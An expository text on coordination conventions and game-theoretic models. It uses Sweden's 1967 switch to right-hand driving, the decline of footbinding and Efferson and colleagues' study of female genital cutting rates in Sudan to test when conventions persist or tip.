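Sweden drove on the left until 1967, while its Nordic neighbours drove on the right. Mackie (1996), in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, points out that Swedes could not have changed sides by individual choice, even if they had all preferred the right, because anyone who tried it alone would have been killed. A religious party in Pakistan, where people drive on the left, once told the pious to drive on the right. It withdrew the order within two weeks, after several serious accidents.

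Suppose driving on the right gives everyone a payoff 1 higher than driving on the left, and a mismatch lowers each driver's payoff by 1,000. Driving on the right is then the better choice once just under half of drivers do it, so it is the safe convention as well as the efficient one. Rare mistakes would favour it in the long run, but a switch from left to right would not happen until nearly half the country's drivers happened to make the same mistake at once.

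The Swedish government switched all drivers from the left side of the road to the right at the same time. Trivector's *Dagen då vi bytte sida* (2015) reports that parliament had rejected the idea several times since the 1920s, and that 82.9% of voters opposed it in a 1955 referendum, partly because they feared more accidents. In 1963, after the Nordic Council urged Sweden to switch, parliament approved the change and the state set up a body to plan it.

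Sweden switched to driving on the right on 3 September 1967, a night the motoring federation FIA describes in *Motormännens Riksförbund (M) celebrates 50 years of driving on the right*. All traffic stopped at 1 am. Bicycles, taxis, buses and trams changed sides at 5 am, and other drivers could set out at 6 am. A long campaign in newspapers, radio and television had made sure everyone knew the plan and knew that others knew it too.

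The switch shows that a central authority can change a convention overnight, even when gradual learning might never change it. It is less certain that the old convention was worse. FIA reports that road safety improved considerably afterwards, but drivers who have just changed sides are likely to be unusually careful. Voters in 1955 may also have thought that driving on the right was better, but not by enough to justify the danger of changing.

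### Footbinding and the marriage market

Mackie's main subject is footbinding, a far more harmful custom. For centuries, many Chinese families tightly bound girls' feet from about the age of six to keep the feet small, which caused great pain and often left the girls crippled. Some families opposed the practice but followed it anyway because they feared their daughters would not otherwise marry well. An imperial ban in 1665 failed completely.

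Yet where footbinding ended, it ended fast. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Beijing, Mackie cites rates of 99% in 1889, 94% in 1899 and zero in 1919. (These are presumably rates among successive groups of girls, since women whose feet were already bound could not have recovered.)

Mackie gives much of the credit for ending footbinding to societies whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. Missionaries founded the first in 1874. The promise about sons was essential because it gave the members' daughters possible husbands.

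The societies also campaigned against the practice, and Mackie explains how this could help a minority's choice spread. Bound feet were a mark of status, so binding gave a family more of an advantage when fewer others did it. We can represent this in the running game by calling natural feet A and bound feet B, and letting a B player earn 7 instead of 4 against an A player. If everyone plays B, a group that switches together gains once it includes more than 75% of the population, but people outside the group still prefer B until about 86% play A. If a campaign convinces everyone that binding is worth 1 point less than they thought, outsiders prefer A once 71% play it, so a group that has reached 75% will bring in everyone else. Real societies could start much smaller, because their members could marry one another instead of meeting partners at random.

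Hill Gates, an anthropologist who surveyed women about footbinding, doubted that the societies mattered much outside the cities and the elite. Her respondents almost never remembered any campaign against the practice. Binding was more common where women did work they could do with bound feet, such as making textiles at home, and Gates argued that it declined as factory goods replaced their products. Mackie considers the two accounts compatible. A rapid decline fits both, so it would help to know whether footbinding ended first where the societies were active or where factory cloth arrived.

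Mackie expected the same kind of pledge to end female genital cutting, in which people remove or injure part of a girl's external genitals for non-medical reasons. Mackie's evidence included a 1980 survey of Somali university students, in which 60% of the women wanted to abolish the practice but 66% planned to have it done to their daughters. Mackie calls this a sure sign of an inferior convention, but the figures imply only that at least 26% of the women and 8% of the men held both views. Mackie later found stronger support in Senegal, where some villages had devised a similar pledge without knowing of the theory, and others nearby had followed.

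### Cutting rates in Sudan

If families cut their daughters mainly to match what others do, nearly everyone in a community should cut or nearly no one should. Efferson, Vogt and colleagues (2015), in *Female genital cutting is not a social coordination norm*, tested this prediction in the Sudanese state of Gezira. They first set out the theory as a game. A marriage is worth b to a family, cutting has a cost of c, and a marriage succeeds only if both families cut or neither does. Cutting is then the better reply when the share of families who cut exceeds

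$$\frac{b+c}{2b}.$$

For example, if b is 10 and c is 2, the threshold is 60%. Any community above it should rise to 100%, and any below it should fall to zero.

Parents may not answer questions about cutting truthfully, so Efferson and colleagues looked for physical evidence. Families in Gezira put henna on a girl's feet when she is cut and at no other time in early childhood. Photographers therefore took pictures of the feet of girls starting school in 45 communities, and doctors asked the girls about cutting during a routine medical examination.

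The results for about 2,300 girls showed no split between high-cutting and low-cutting communities. One community had a cutting rate of 100%, and the other 44 were spread between the extremes without a gap. A statistical model that gave each community its own rate fitted far better than one with only two types of community, even after a penalty for its extra complexity.

A community might still contain two groups that have different conventions and don't intermarry. Efferson and colleagues tested for this by measuring whether 2,260 adults associated cut or uncut girls with positive words. Two conventions should have produced two clusters of scores, but there was a single peak, both overall and within each community. They conclude that families are not collectively trapped in the way the simple model describes, although some do care about a marriage partner's practice.

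This evidence counts strongly against a model in which all families have the same payoffs, but less against one in which families differ. Suppose 30% of families always cut for religious reasons, 30% never do, and the other 40% cut only if more than 60% of the community does. The cutting rate can stay at either 30% or 70%. If the shares of committed families vary from place to place, communities could have almost any rate, even though many families still follow others. Communities at different stages of abandoning the practice would also show a range of rates.

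The distinction affects policy because development agencies organise public declarations in the hope of tipping whole communities into abandoning cutting. According to a University of Zurich announcement, Vogt warned that such events may simply gather families who were already inclined to stop, and have little effect on those who cut for reasons of their own.

### What people would earn under the other convention

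These cases provide little evidence on whether learning favours safety over efficiency. In the driving example and in Efferson and colleagues' game, the better convention is also the safe one. The same is true of keyboards if a mismatch between typist and keyboard is equally useless whichever layout the typist knows. If people in these cases are stuck with a worse convention, it is because of their history and the long wait for a change, not because the worse convention is safer.

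The models predict local uniformity and sudden change, but both can have other causes. Neighbours may behave alike because they face the same prices or share a religion, and they may all change when a factory opens nearby. To show that a convention is inefficient, a researcher also has to find out what people would earn if everyone followed the alternative. Researchers can sometimes measure this in an experiment, as with typing speed, or compare outcomes before and after a planned switch like Sweden's. Otherwise, a researcher who finds everyone playing B and earning 6 cannot tell from their behaviour whether they would earn 8 or 5 if everyone played A.
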